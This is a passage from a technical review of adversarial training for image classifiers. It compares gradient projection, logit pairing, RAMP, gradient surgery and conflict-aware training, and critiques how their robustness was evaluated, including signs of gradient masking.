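| (3, 4) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (−3, 4) | −15 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| (30, 40) | 150 | 150 | 825 |

The adversarial update is (5, 0) in each row. When the natural and adversarial updates agree, the theorem's projection improves the clean loss as much as the adversarial update does, because it keeps that update's full component along the natural direction. When they conflict, the projection raises the clean loss half as much as the adversarial update does, which is also what an adversarial step of half the length would do.

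AT-GP improves clean performance further only if the natural update is longer than the adversarial one, as in the last row. The extra length can speed up learning on clean images, but it violates the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem no longer shows that robustness benefits too.

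## Does pairing logits help?

Gradient projection combines natural and adversarial training through the network's weights, whereas logit pairing works on the network's outputs. A logit-pairing loss penalises differences between the scores that a network gives two related images, such as a photograph and its attacked copy. RAMP uses both techniques, so we can learn little about projection from its results unless we know what pairing contributes.

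### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from ordinary mixed training on clean and attacked images and added one term. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits for an image $x$, and $x'$ is its attacked copy, the loss for a batch of $m$ images is

$$L_{\text{mixed}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert^2$$

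Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) for a clean image and (1, 2, 0) for its attacked copy. The squared difference is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Mixed training only teaches the network that both images show a cat. The extra term also teaches it that the attacked image resembles this particular cat more than any other. Kannan and colleagues hoped this would lead the network to use features that survive an attack, such as the position of the ears.

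Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that take less compute because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, which usually belong to different classes. The researchers had included it only as a control, and its apparent robustness surprised them. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, with noisy training images, it kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for mixed adversarial training.

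The best-known result was on ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. Adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy under attack, while the best earlier defence had 1.5%. Kannan and colleagues' mixed training without pairing reached 3.9%, so pairing appeared to add 24 points. Clean accuracy was 72%, about 6 points below what Kurakin and colleagues had measured for natural training with the same architecture.

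The attacks behind these figures took at most ten steps. They were also targeted, meaning that each tried to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is harder than making it choose any wrong class.

### Stronger attacks

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the same perturbation budget and random target classes but ran the attack for longer. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

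Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and a random direction. The surface was bumpier than for a naturally trained network, and the loss was sometimes unusually low close to the image. PGD follows the slope, so it makes slow progress on such a surface. It needed more steps than on the natural network but still succeeded, so the ten-step tests had mostly measured how slowly it moved.

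This result doesn't directly refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. They had also trained the released network with only pairing and the clean loss, whereas their paper mainly recommends adding pairing to mixed training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the recommended version too. They trained networks with and without each kind of pairing, then attacked them with PGD, searching for the most damaging step size and number of steps and restarting from many random points. The table compares their default PGD attack with the strongest one, using a perturbation budget of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 (twice the usual budget) on CIFAR-10.

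| Training | MNIST: default attack (%) | MNIST: strongest (%) | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: default attack (%) | CIFAR-10: strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean loss + adversarial pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 71.5 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Half-clean batches | 95.6 | 88.2 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
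| Half-clean batches + adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Attacked images only | 95.2 | 88.0 | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Attacked images only + adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing did better. When it was added to training on batches in which half the images were clean, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points. When it was added to training on attacked images only, it seemed to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3 points under the default attack but lowered it by 0.3 under the strongest.

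The clean loss with adversarial pairing gives the most encouraging result. On CIFAR-10, it beats training on attacked images alone by 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 4.0 points under the strongest attack. But the same method failed on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy under the strongest attack was at most 1.4%. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not overcome.

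Where pairing improved accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by much more. With half-clean batches, accuracy under attack rose from 17.9% to 20.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 54.7% to 37.4%. With attacked images only, accuracy under attack rose by 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 test images, while clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 37.0%.

The choice of training attack mattered more than pairing. Half-clean training with attacks aimed at the least likely class gave 46.3% clean accuracy and 9.4% accuracy under attack. Adding pairing changed these to 45.2% and 13.5%. Switching to untargeted training attacks, without pairing, gave 54.7% and 17.9%. Engstrom and colleagues had criticised the targeted training attacks because they don't use the change that raises the loss most, which Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem requires.

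The large ImageNet gain and the two attack-free methods did not hold up, but the idea of making clean and attacked predictions agree did. TRADES includes a loss term that encourages this agreement. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 had AutoAttack accuracy 6.1 points higher than one trained with ordinary adversarial training, though Ye and colleagues measured an advantage of at most 0.8 points on a different network.

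### Why pairing can lower clean accuracy

A pairing loss doesn't use the correct label, so it is zero for a network that gives every image the same output. Only the classification loss prevents training from producing such a network.

Pairing can also pull good predictions towards bad ones. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 on the clean image and trails by 2 on the attacked one. The squared difference between these margins is 36, and reducing it by gradient descent moves both margins towards each other by the same amount. A small step might move them to 3.4 and −1.4, which improves the prediction for the attacked image but makes the one for the clean image less certain.

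A stop-gradient treats the clean output as a fixed target, so the pairing loss only pushes the attacked output towards it. The clean output may still change, because both images pass through the same weights.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* tests this remedy. The researchers combined the clean and adversarial classification losses with a loss that pairs the features in the network's last layer before the logits. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the pairing and classification losses averaged 0.06, and the two gradients conflicted on over 40% of the weights.

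Two unrelated gradients would also have a cosine near zero and disagree in sign on about half the weights, so these measurements are weak evidence of the gradient conflict the paper describes. Splitting the pairing loss in two gives stronger evidence. When the researchers kept only the part that pulls clean features towards attacked ones, its gradient clearly opposed the classification gradient. The cosine rose to 0.68 when they kept only the other part, as a stop-gradient does.

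The next table shows what this did for accuracy. Separate normalisation here applies only during training.

| ResNet-18 trained with | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 82.93 | 46.50 | 60.23 | 19.66 |
| Pairing + stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 61.55 | 20.15 |
| Pairing + separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 62.41 | 22.45 |
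| Pairing + both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 67.04 | 22.25 |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone removed most of the conflict but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to losing half of the pairing force, which lets clean and attacked features drift further apart, so that shared normalisation suits neither. Once each kind of image had its own normalisation layers, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.3. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2.

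Models whose clean and attacked features were more similar weren't necessarily more robust either. Plain pairing gave these features a cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method the researchers measured. Their full method reached only 0.9450 but was more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

The remedy also works on logits. TRADES had 81.25% clean accuracy and 48.54% under AutoAttack, while a modified version with a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and an adversarial classification loss had 85.62% and 48.58%. Without the stop-gradient, the modified version had 82.13% and 48.97%, so the stop-gradient adds about 3.5 points of clean accuracy and lowers robustness by 0.4 points.

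A gain in clean accuracy at one setting could still be a move along the same tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. The best evidence against this comes from a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, where the researchers varied the training budget of a strengthened TRADES that also perturbs the weights. This baseline reached 89.36% clean and 50.67% robust accuracy when trained at 4/255, and 87.76% clean and 52.63% robust at 5/255. Their full pairing method, trained at 9/255, reached 89.83% clean and 52.60% robust, about 2 points more clean accuracy at nearly the same robustness. The comparison is less clear at higher robustness, since the strengthened TRADES reached 55.35% robust accuracy when trained at 8/255, with 84.88% clean accuracy.

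In this method, the target features for attacked images come from the network with its clean normalisation layers. With those layers, a ResNet-18 classifies 92.84% of clean images correctly but only 1.98% under PGD. The network therefore learns to imitate, on attacked images, a version of itself that is accurate but has almost no robustness. Another method, which takes the target from a separate network trained on clean images, reached 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% under AutoAttack, close to the results of the modified TRADES.

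### How RAMP pairs two attacks

RAMP's pairing loss compares two attacked copies of the same image, each made with a different kind of attack, and uses no clean images. It is meant to raise union accuracy.

A ResNet-18 trained only against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 has 48.1% accuracy under l∞ attacks and 59.8% under l2 attacks, but 7.7% under l1 attacks. Its union accuracy is therefore at most 7.7%. Jiang and Singh list it as 38.5%, but that is the average of the three figures. Training such a network further on l1 attacks fixes this weakness, but the network loses much of its l∞ robustness within one epoch.

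The pairing loss is meant to preserve that robustness. For each batch, RAMP proceeds as follows.

1. Attack every image twice, once within the l∞ budget and once within the l1 budget.
2. For each image, take the cross-entropy of whichever copy has the higher loss, and average these values to get $L_{\max}$.
3. Select the images whose l∞ copy the network still labels correctly, in other words those where the l∞ attack failed.
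4. On the selected images, measure how far the probabilities for the l1 copy differ from those for the l∞ copy, and add this to the loss with weight λ.

If $p$ and $r$ are the probabilities for the l∞ and l1 copies, and $n_c$ is the number of selected images, the loss is

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,\log\frac{p_{ik}}{r_{ik}}$$

The double sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the network gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the l∞ copy and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the l1 copy. The l1 copy has the higher cross-entropy, −log 0.2 = 1.61. The divergence is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log(3/7) = 0.40, so with λ = 2 the total loss is 2.42. If the network had mislabelled the l∞ copy, the loss would include only the cross-entropy.

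Step 3 ensures that the l1 prediction never moves towards a wrong l∞ prediction. It doesn't stop the l∞ prediction from moving towards a wrong l1 prediction, because the published formula and pseudocode contain no stop-gradient. Jiang and Singh tried replacing the KL divergence with two other measures of difference, but don't report a version with a stop-gradient.

### Why l∞ and l1?

Pairing only two of the three attacks saves time but requires choosing which two. Jiang and Singh propose the two whose sets of allowed changes have the largest volumes, and say that these are l∞ and l1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. But for images of 3,072 numbers, the standard formulas give volumes of roughly $10^{-3694}$ for l∞, $10^{-4390}$ for l2 and $10^{-5141}$ for l1, so the rule would select l∞ and l2.

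The choice of l∞ and l1 is still a good one, for a different geometric reason. Any change with an l2 norm of at most

$$\sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$$

is a weighted average of one change within the l1 budget and one within the l∞ budget. The l2 budget is only 0.5. If the decision boundary were flat, a network that withstood both l1 and l∞ attacks would automatically withstand l2 attacks. Real boundaries are curved, but the l2 accuracies of networks trained on the other two attacks are usually the highest of the three.

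In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) had already used the geometry of these sets to design E-AT, RAMP's main competitor. E-AT attacks each batch with either l1 or l∞, chosen at random, and needs up to three times less computation than other methods that train against several norms.

With an l2 budget of 1.5, training on other attacks no longer protects well against l2 attacks. E-AT, which never trains on l2 attacks, has only 25.5% accuracy against them, and its union accuracy is also 25.5%. Jiang and Singh instead pair l2 with l∞ and reach 37.1% union accuracy, though clean accuracy falls from 83.5% to 74.4%.

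### Training from scratch

Jiang and Singh's main comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with means and spreads over five runs. MAX trains on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image, AVG trains on the average of all three, and MSD searches for the most damaging direction among the three norms at every attack step. The figures for the competing methods come from Croce and Hein.

| Method | Clean (%) | Union (%) | l1 (%) | l2 (%) | l∞ (%) |
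|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 0.7 | 40.8 ± 0.7 |
| MAX | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 48.6 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 0.4 | 45.7 ± 0.9 |
| MSD | 81.1 ± 1.1 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 49.5 ± 1.2 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 44.9 ± 0.6 |
| E-AT | 82.2 ± 1.8 | 42.4 ± 0.6 | 53.6 ± 0.1 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 48.3 ± 0.6 | 65.8 ± 0.2 | 46.0 ± 0.5 |
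| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 ± 0.3 | 44.0 ± 0.2 | 48.4 ± 0.2 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 45.5 ± 0.3 |

With λ = 5, RAMP has the highest union accuracy, but its lead of 0.6 points over MAX is no larger than the spread between runs. The result for λ = 2 is more convincing, because RAMP matches MAX in union accuracy with 1.7 points more clean accuracy, and matches E-AT in clean accuracy with 1.6 points more union accuracy. An epoch takes 157 seconds with RAMP and 219 with MAX, but RAMP takes twice as long as E-AT.

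RAMP has higher union accuracy than E-AT because it is more accurate against l∞ attacks, which limit E-AT's union accuracy. E-AT is 5 points more accurate against l1 attacks, but few of the additional images it classifies correctly under l1 attacks are also classified correctly under l∞ attacks.

On a larger network, a WRN-28-10, whether RAMP beats E-AT depends on whose implementation of E-AT we use. RAMP with TRADES reached 79.9% clean and 45.8% union accuracy. That is better than the 79.2% and 44.0% that Jiang and Singh got from their own implementation of E-AT with TRADES, but Croce and Hein reported 79.9% and 46.4% for the same combination.

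None of these results isolates the effect of pairing, because RAMP trained from scratch also uses gradient projection. Jiang and Singh varied λ from 1.5 to 6 and found that clean accuracy falls as λ rises, but they never set it to zero. Varying β with λ fixed doesn't isolate the effect of projection either, since β also shortens the adversarial step.

### Fine-tuning without projection

Fine-tuning separates the two techniques better. RAMP starts from a network already trained against l∞ attacks and trains it for a few more epochs. Jiang and Singh's fine-tuning algorithm uses only $L_{\max}$ and the pairing loss. It has no natural update, projection or β, so its results are not evidence for bringing natural training into adversarial training.

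MAX is the most informative comparison because it also trains on the worst attack but doesn't pair logits. The table gives clean and union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three sets of budgets, with λ = 2 when training from scratch and 0.5 when fine-tuning.

| Budgets | MAX, from scratch (%) | RAMP, from scratch (%) | MAX, fine-tuned (%) | RAMP, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80.4 / 44.0 | 82.1 / 44.0 | 82.2 / 42.2 | 81.5 / 42.9 |
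| l∞ lowered to 2/255 | 85.6 / 56.4 | 86.3 / 59.1 | 85.7 / 60.0 | 85.8 / 60.1 |
| l2 raised to 1.5 | 74.6 / 35.6 | 74.4 / 37.1 | 74.8 / 36.6 | 74.9 / 36.9 |

In fine-tuning, the two methods are almost equal at two of the three settings. At the usual budgets, RAMP gains 0.7 points of union accuracy and loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The larger advantages all appear in training from scratch, where RAMP also uses projection. Projection, or the shorter steps and weight averaging that come with it, may contribute more than pairing. But fine-tuning lasts only three epochs and uses a smaller λ, so pairing has less opportunity to affect the results. Training from scratch with λ = 0 would show which contributes more.

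Changing the form of the pairing loss mostly trades clean accuracy against union accuracy. With λ = 1.5, fine-tuning gave 81.6% clean and 42.9% union accuracy with a cosine loss, 80.9% and 43.1% with the KL divergence, and 80.4% and 43.5% with a squared difference. The three losses have different scales, so the same λ may just enforce pairing more strongly with some than with others.

Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with E-AT at twelve other combinations of budgets, both training from scratch and fine-tuning, and report larger gains. In all 24 comparisons, RAMP had higher union accuracy, by 1.3 to 11.6 points, and lower clean accuracy.

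The same pattern appears on ImageNet. For XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, one epoch of fine-tuning with RAMP gave 29.1% union accuracy and 66.0% clean accuracy, compared with 23.4% and 68.4% with E-AT. The gain in union accuracy came entirely from l1 attacks, where accuracy rose from 23.8% to 30.0%. Accuracy under l∞ and l2 attacks fell by about 2 points each. One CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-70-16 with extra training data, is an exception because RAMP raised both its clean accuracy, from 89.6% to 90.6%, and its union accuracy, from 51.6% to 53.3%.

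Some of RAMP's advantage in these comparisons comes from additional computation, because one epoch takes about twice as long as with E-AT. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for longer, seven epochs of RAMP gave 82.1% clean and 43.8% union accuracy. Fifteen epochs of E-AT, which took about the same time, gave 84.6% and 43.2%. With roughly equal computation, RAMP's union accuracy was 0.6 points higher and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

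## What should be done when the two gradients disagree?

In a layer where the natural and adversarial updates conflict, AT-GP drops the natural one. Other methods keep the natural gradient. Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each gradient, and conflict-aware training turns the adversarial gradient towards the natural one. Null-space projection tries to allow only adversarial updates that don't change the network's predictions for clean images.

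### Gradient surgery

Multi-task learning trains one network to do several jobs, such as recognising the objects in a scene and estimating how far away they are. Each task has its own loss and gradient, so a step that helps one can harm another. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative. Their method, PCGrad, then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

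$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\, g_1$$

If the gradients don't conflict, they stay as they are. The training step uses their sum in either case.

Suppose the adversarial gradient is (5, 0) and the clean gradient is (−3, 4), so their cosine is −0.6. Surgery changes the adversarial gradient to (5, 0) + 0.6 × (−3, 4) = (3.2, 2.4), which is at right angles to the original clean gradient. It changes the clean gradient to (0, 4), and the two altered gradients sum to (3.2, 6.4). The original gradients sum to (2, 4), so surgery has made the step 60% longer without changing its direction.

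This happens whenever the two gradients are equally long. In general, if the lengths are $L_a$ and $L_c$ and the cosine is $c < 0$, the result is

$$\left(1 - c\,\frac{L_c}{L_a}\right) g_a + \left(1 - c\,\frac{L_a}{L_c}\right) g_c$$

so the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If the adversarial gradient is (50, 0) instead, the plain sum is (47, 4), and a step of size η raises the clean loss by about 125η. Surgery gives the clean gradient a weight of 7 and the adversarial one a weight of 1.06. The update becomes (32, 28), which lowers the clean loss by 16η and still lowers the adversarial loss.

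Yu and colleagues' theory fits this pattern. They point out that conflict does no harm on its own, because the sum of the gradients is the right direction for lowering the sum of the losses. They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in length and with high curvature, which makes a step overestimate its gain on the dominant task and underestimate the loss on the other. For surgery to be sure of beating the plain sum in a single step, their theorem requires

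$$c \le -\frac{2 L_a L_c}{L_a^2 + L_c^2}$$

as well as enough curvature and a large enough step. With equal lengths, only exactly opposite gradients satisfy this. With lengths of 50 and 5, any cosine below about −0.2 does.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, and for working well only if the projections happen in random order. Order doesn't matter with just a clean and an adversarial gradient, since there is only one pair to project, but the lack of a clear objective does. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses and small steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. The gradients are opposite at every network on the frontier between the two training losses, unless one of them is zero, because otherwise some small step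 would lower both losses. PCGrad can therefore stop anywhere along the frontier, without anyone having chosen the tradeoff between the two losses.

### Turning the adversarial gradient towards the clean one

In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to clean and adversarial gradients. They argue that a fixed weighted sum of the two losses leaves the network stuck at poor solutions because the gradients conflict. Their method, CA-AT, replaces the fixed weight with a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. For each batch, CA-AT does the following:

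1. Compute the clean gradient $g_c$, the adversarial gradient $g_a$ and their cosine φ.
2. If φ is at most γ, add just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine up to γ.
3. If φ is above γ, use the clean gradient alone.

The amount to add in step 2 follows from splitting the adversarial gradient into a part along the clean gradient, of length $L_a\varphi$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $L_a\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$. Adding $k g_c$ lengthens the first part by $kL_c$ and leaves the second unchanged. A vector has cosine γ with the clean gradient when the ratio of these parts is $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, so

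$$\frac{L_a\varphi + kL_c}{L_a\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{L_a}{L_c}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \varphi\right)$$

Suppose the gradients are equally long, their cosine is 0.2 and γ is 0.8. Then k = (0.8 × 0.98)/0.6 − 0.2 ≈ 1.11. With a clean gradient of (5, 0) and an adversarial gradient of (1, 4.90), the update is (6.53, 4.90). Its length is 8.16, so its cosine with the clean gradient is 6.53/8.16 = 0.8, as intended. An equal-weight sum of the same gradients would have a cosine of 0.77 with the clean one, so CA-AT changes little here except the step length.

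*Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) had already derived this formula for multilingual translation models, where gradients often agreed weakly, so gradient surgery rarely changed them. Surgery is the special case with a target cosine of 0. In *Gradient Vaccine*, the target followed the average cosine observed for each pair of languages, whereas CA-AT uses the same γ throughout training.

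The next table gives k for γ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length.

| Cosine of the two gradients | Clean gradient added (k) | Clean share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.67 | 63% |
| −0.2 | 1.51 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| above 0.8 | clean gradient only | 100% |

CA-AT adds more of the clean gradient as conflict grows, while AT-GP drops the natural update. Xue and colleagues designed CA-AT this way because they prioritize clean accuracy. The same priority explains step 3, but that step makes the update change abruptly. If the cosine rises from 0.79 to 0.81, an almost purely adversarial step becomes a purely natural one. No value of γ gives ordinary adversarial training, and both extremes lead towards natural training. As γ approaches 1, the clean gradient dominates the adversarial one, and if γ is below the usual cosine, most batches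 use only the clean gradient.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the danger of simply adding the two gradients with an example in which they are equally long and exactly opposite. The gradients cancel, so training stops. But CA-AT's update is also zero in this example, because its formula gives k = 1 for a cosine of −1 and neither gradient has a component perpendicular to the other.

The methods differ more clearly when the conflict is less extreme. The table again uses the gradients (5, 0) and (−3, 4), treating AT-GP's epoch-long updates as if they were gradients. The last two columns show the first-order decrease in each loss per unit of step size.

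| Method | Update | Fall in clean loss | Fall in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial gradient alone | (5, 0) | −15 | 25 |
| Average of the two gradients | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient surgery | (3.2, 6.4) | 16 | 16 |
| AT-GP, β = 0.5 | (2.5, 0) | −7.5 | 12.5 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | (0, 6.67) | 26.7 | 0 |

The updates have different lengths, so only the signs and proportions are comparable. AT-GP raises the clean loss to lower the adversarial loss. CA-AT lowers only the clean loss, and its step would raise the adversarial loss if the cosine were below −0.6.

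### Does conflict grow with the attack budget?

Xue and colleagues measure conflict by

$$\mu = \lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,(1-\cos(g_c, g_a))$$

For the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0), μ is 25 × 0.4 = 10, and for (−3, 4) and (5, 0) it is 25 × 1.6 = 40. Gradients a tenth as long at the same angles would give 0.1 and 0.4. μ reflects both the angle between the gradients and how far training still has to go, and Xue and colleagues read a small μ as a sign that both losses have converged and that the gradients agree.

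A small μ can also mean that training has minimized only one of the losses. Imagine a network with a single weight w, a clean loss of (w − 1)² and an adversarial loss of (w + 1)². Every w from −1 to 1 is on the frontier, and μ equals 8(1 − w²). μ is zero at the ends, where one loss is 0 and the other is 4. It is largest at w = 0, where both losses are 1, so reducing μ would push the network away from this balanced solution.

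Their theorem states that μ is at most a constant times ε² for an l2 attack budget of ε, and at most a constant times d²ε² for an l∞ budget on images with d values. The proof starts from an identity that follows from expanding the squared distance between the two gradients:

$$\mu = \tfrac12\left(\lVert g_a - g_c\rVert^2 - (\lVert g_a\rVert - \lVert g_c\rVert)^2\right) \le \tfrac12 \lVert g_a - g_c\rVert^2$$

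A small change δ to the image changes the weight gradient by roughly Hδ, where the matrix H describes how the gradient responds to each colour value. The squared length of Hδ is at most the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$ times the squared length of δ, and the theorem follows. For l∞ attacks, the squared length of δ is at most dε², so the factor d² is d times larger than necessary, which is 3,072 times for CIFAR-10.

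Doubling the budget quadruples the upper bound on μ, but μ itself could stay the same, so the bound doesn't establish that conflict grows. H also depends on the weights, and training against a larger budget produces different weights, perhaps ones whose gradients respond less to changes in the image. Finally, the approximation assumes a small change to the image.

Measurements in the 2024 version of *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* give more direct support. Xue, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart. For such a model, the exact worst-case change is to shift every pixel by the full budget against the sign of its weight, so weak attacks and gradient masking can't distort the result. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically and both clean and adversarial accuracy fell.

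Conflict did grow with the budget in this experiment, but accuracy fell because the task became harder. The experiment doesn't support the idea that conflict traps training at poor solutions, because both losses of a logistic regression are convex and so have no poor local minima.

Xue and colleagues plot μ during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for two residual networks and several training attacks, all with the same budget. The value of μ is lower with CA-AT than with ordinary adversarial training or an equal-weight sum. But one would expect a method that favours the clean gradient to lower μ anyway, since a network that fits its clean images well has a short clean gradient whatever the angle. Ye and colleagues object to all such measures because lengths and angles compare the gradients with each other but don't measure how a step changes the network's predictions on attacked images.

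### CA-AT under stronger attacks

Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.8 and compared it with one trained on an equal-weight sum of the clean and adversarial losses. AutoPGD (a self-adjusting version of PGD, here with cross-entropy loss) and FAB are attacks from AutoAttack.

| Test | CA-AT (%) | Equal-weight sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
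| PGD, 32/255 | 70.3 | 38.8 |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 63.0 | 40.0 |
| AutoPGD, 32/255 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| FAB, 8/255 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Targeted FAB, 8/255 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Targeted FAB, 32/255 | 40.4 | 45.1 |

An appendix table in the 2024 version gives 35.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same ResNet-18 that was reported at 74.4% at 8/255. The higher figure would be remarkable for that architecture. With γ = 0.9, accuracy is 90.1% on clean inputs, 70.2% under PGD and 24.7% under AutoAttack.

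For ordinary adversarial training, Ye and colleagues found an accuracy gap of only about 4 points between PGD and AutoAttack. The gap for CA-AT is 39 points at γ = 0.8 and 45 at γ = 0.9, so PGD missed a successful attack on more than half of the images that survived it, which is a sign of gradient masking. The targeted attack with the difference of logits ratio, which still works when logits are large, alone lowers accuracy to 40.0%.

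The results at larger budgets point the same way. Quadrupling the budget lowers CA-AT's PGD accuracy by only 4 points, and Athalye and colleagues list such a small drop as a warning sign. However, the equal-weight sum also keeps 38.8% at 32/255, whereas the adversarially trained network in *MMA Training* kept 0.2% at that budget. Something in the test must therefore have weakened the attack on both CA-AT and the equal-weight sum. If PGD took ten steps of 2/255, as it did in training, it could move a colour value by at most 20/255 from its starting point, which could leave part of the 32/255 budget unused. That limit can't explain why CA-AT still keeps 73.1% at 16/255.

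Batch normalisation may be part of the explanation. Xue and colleagues switched off the running mean and variance in every normalisation layer, which they describe as a trick to boost robustness. In common software, such a layer normalises each test batch with that batch's own mean and variance. The prediction for an image then depends on the other images in its batch, and attacking one image changes how the others are normalised. Batches of clean images are also normalised with different statistics from batches of attacked images. As with separate normalisation layers, the clean and robust accuracies may therefore not belong to one fixed classifier. Testing the trained networks with fixed normalisation values would show how much this matters.

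The 2024 version presents a test with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as evidence against gradient masking. CA-AT kept 73.4% accuracy and the equal-weight sum 68.1%. But a naturally trained ResNet-18, which should have almost no robustness, kept 70.3%. Since the attack failed against this undefended network, it can't reveal hidden weaknesses in a defended one.

Another table reports an average accuracy of 65.1% over eleven attacks for γ = 0.8. The lowest of the eleven accuracies, 35.2%, is more relevant because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. The ResNet-34 results also contain a probable copying error. The baseline's four accuracies under a one-step attack (53.27%, 27.62%, 14.28% and 8.8%) are identical to those of the ResNet-18 baseline under a targeted l2 attack.

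The appendix table lists only CA-AT networks, so it has no AutoAttack result for the equal-weight baseline to compare with CA-AT's 35.2%. AutoAttack includes AutoPGD, so if the settings were the same, the baseline's AutoAttack accuracy is at most its AutoPGD accuracy of about 40.0%, and it might be no more robust than CA-AT. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 79.7% clean and 47.6% AutoAttack accuracy for TRADES with a ResNet-18. CA-AT has 3.7 points more clean accuracy and 11.6 points less robust accuracy than that paper reports for ordinary adversarial training.

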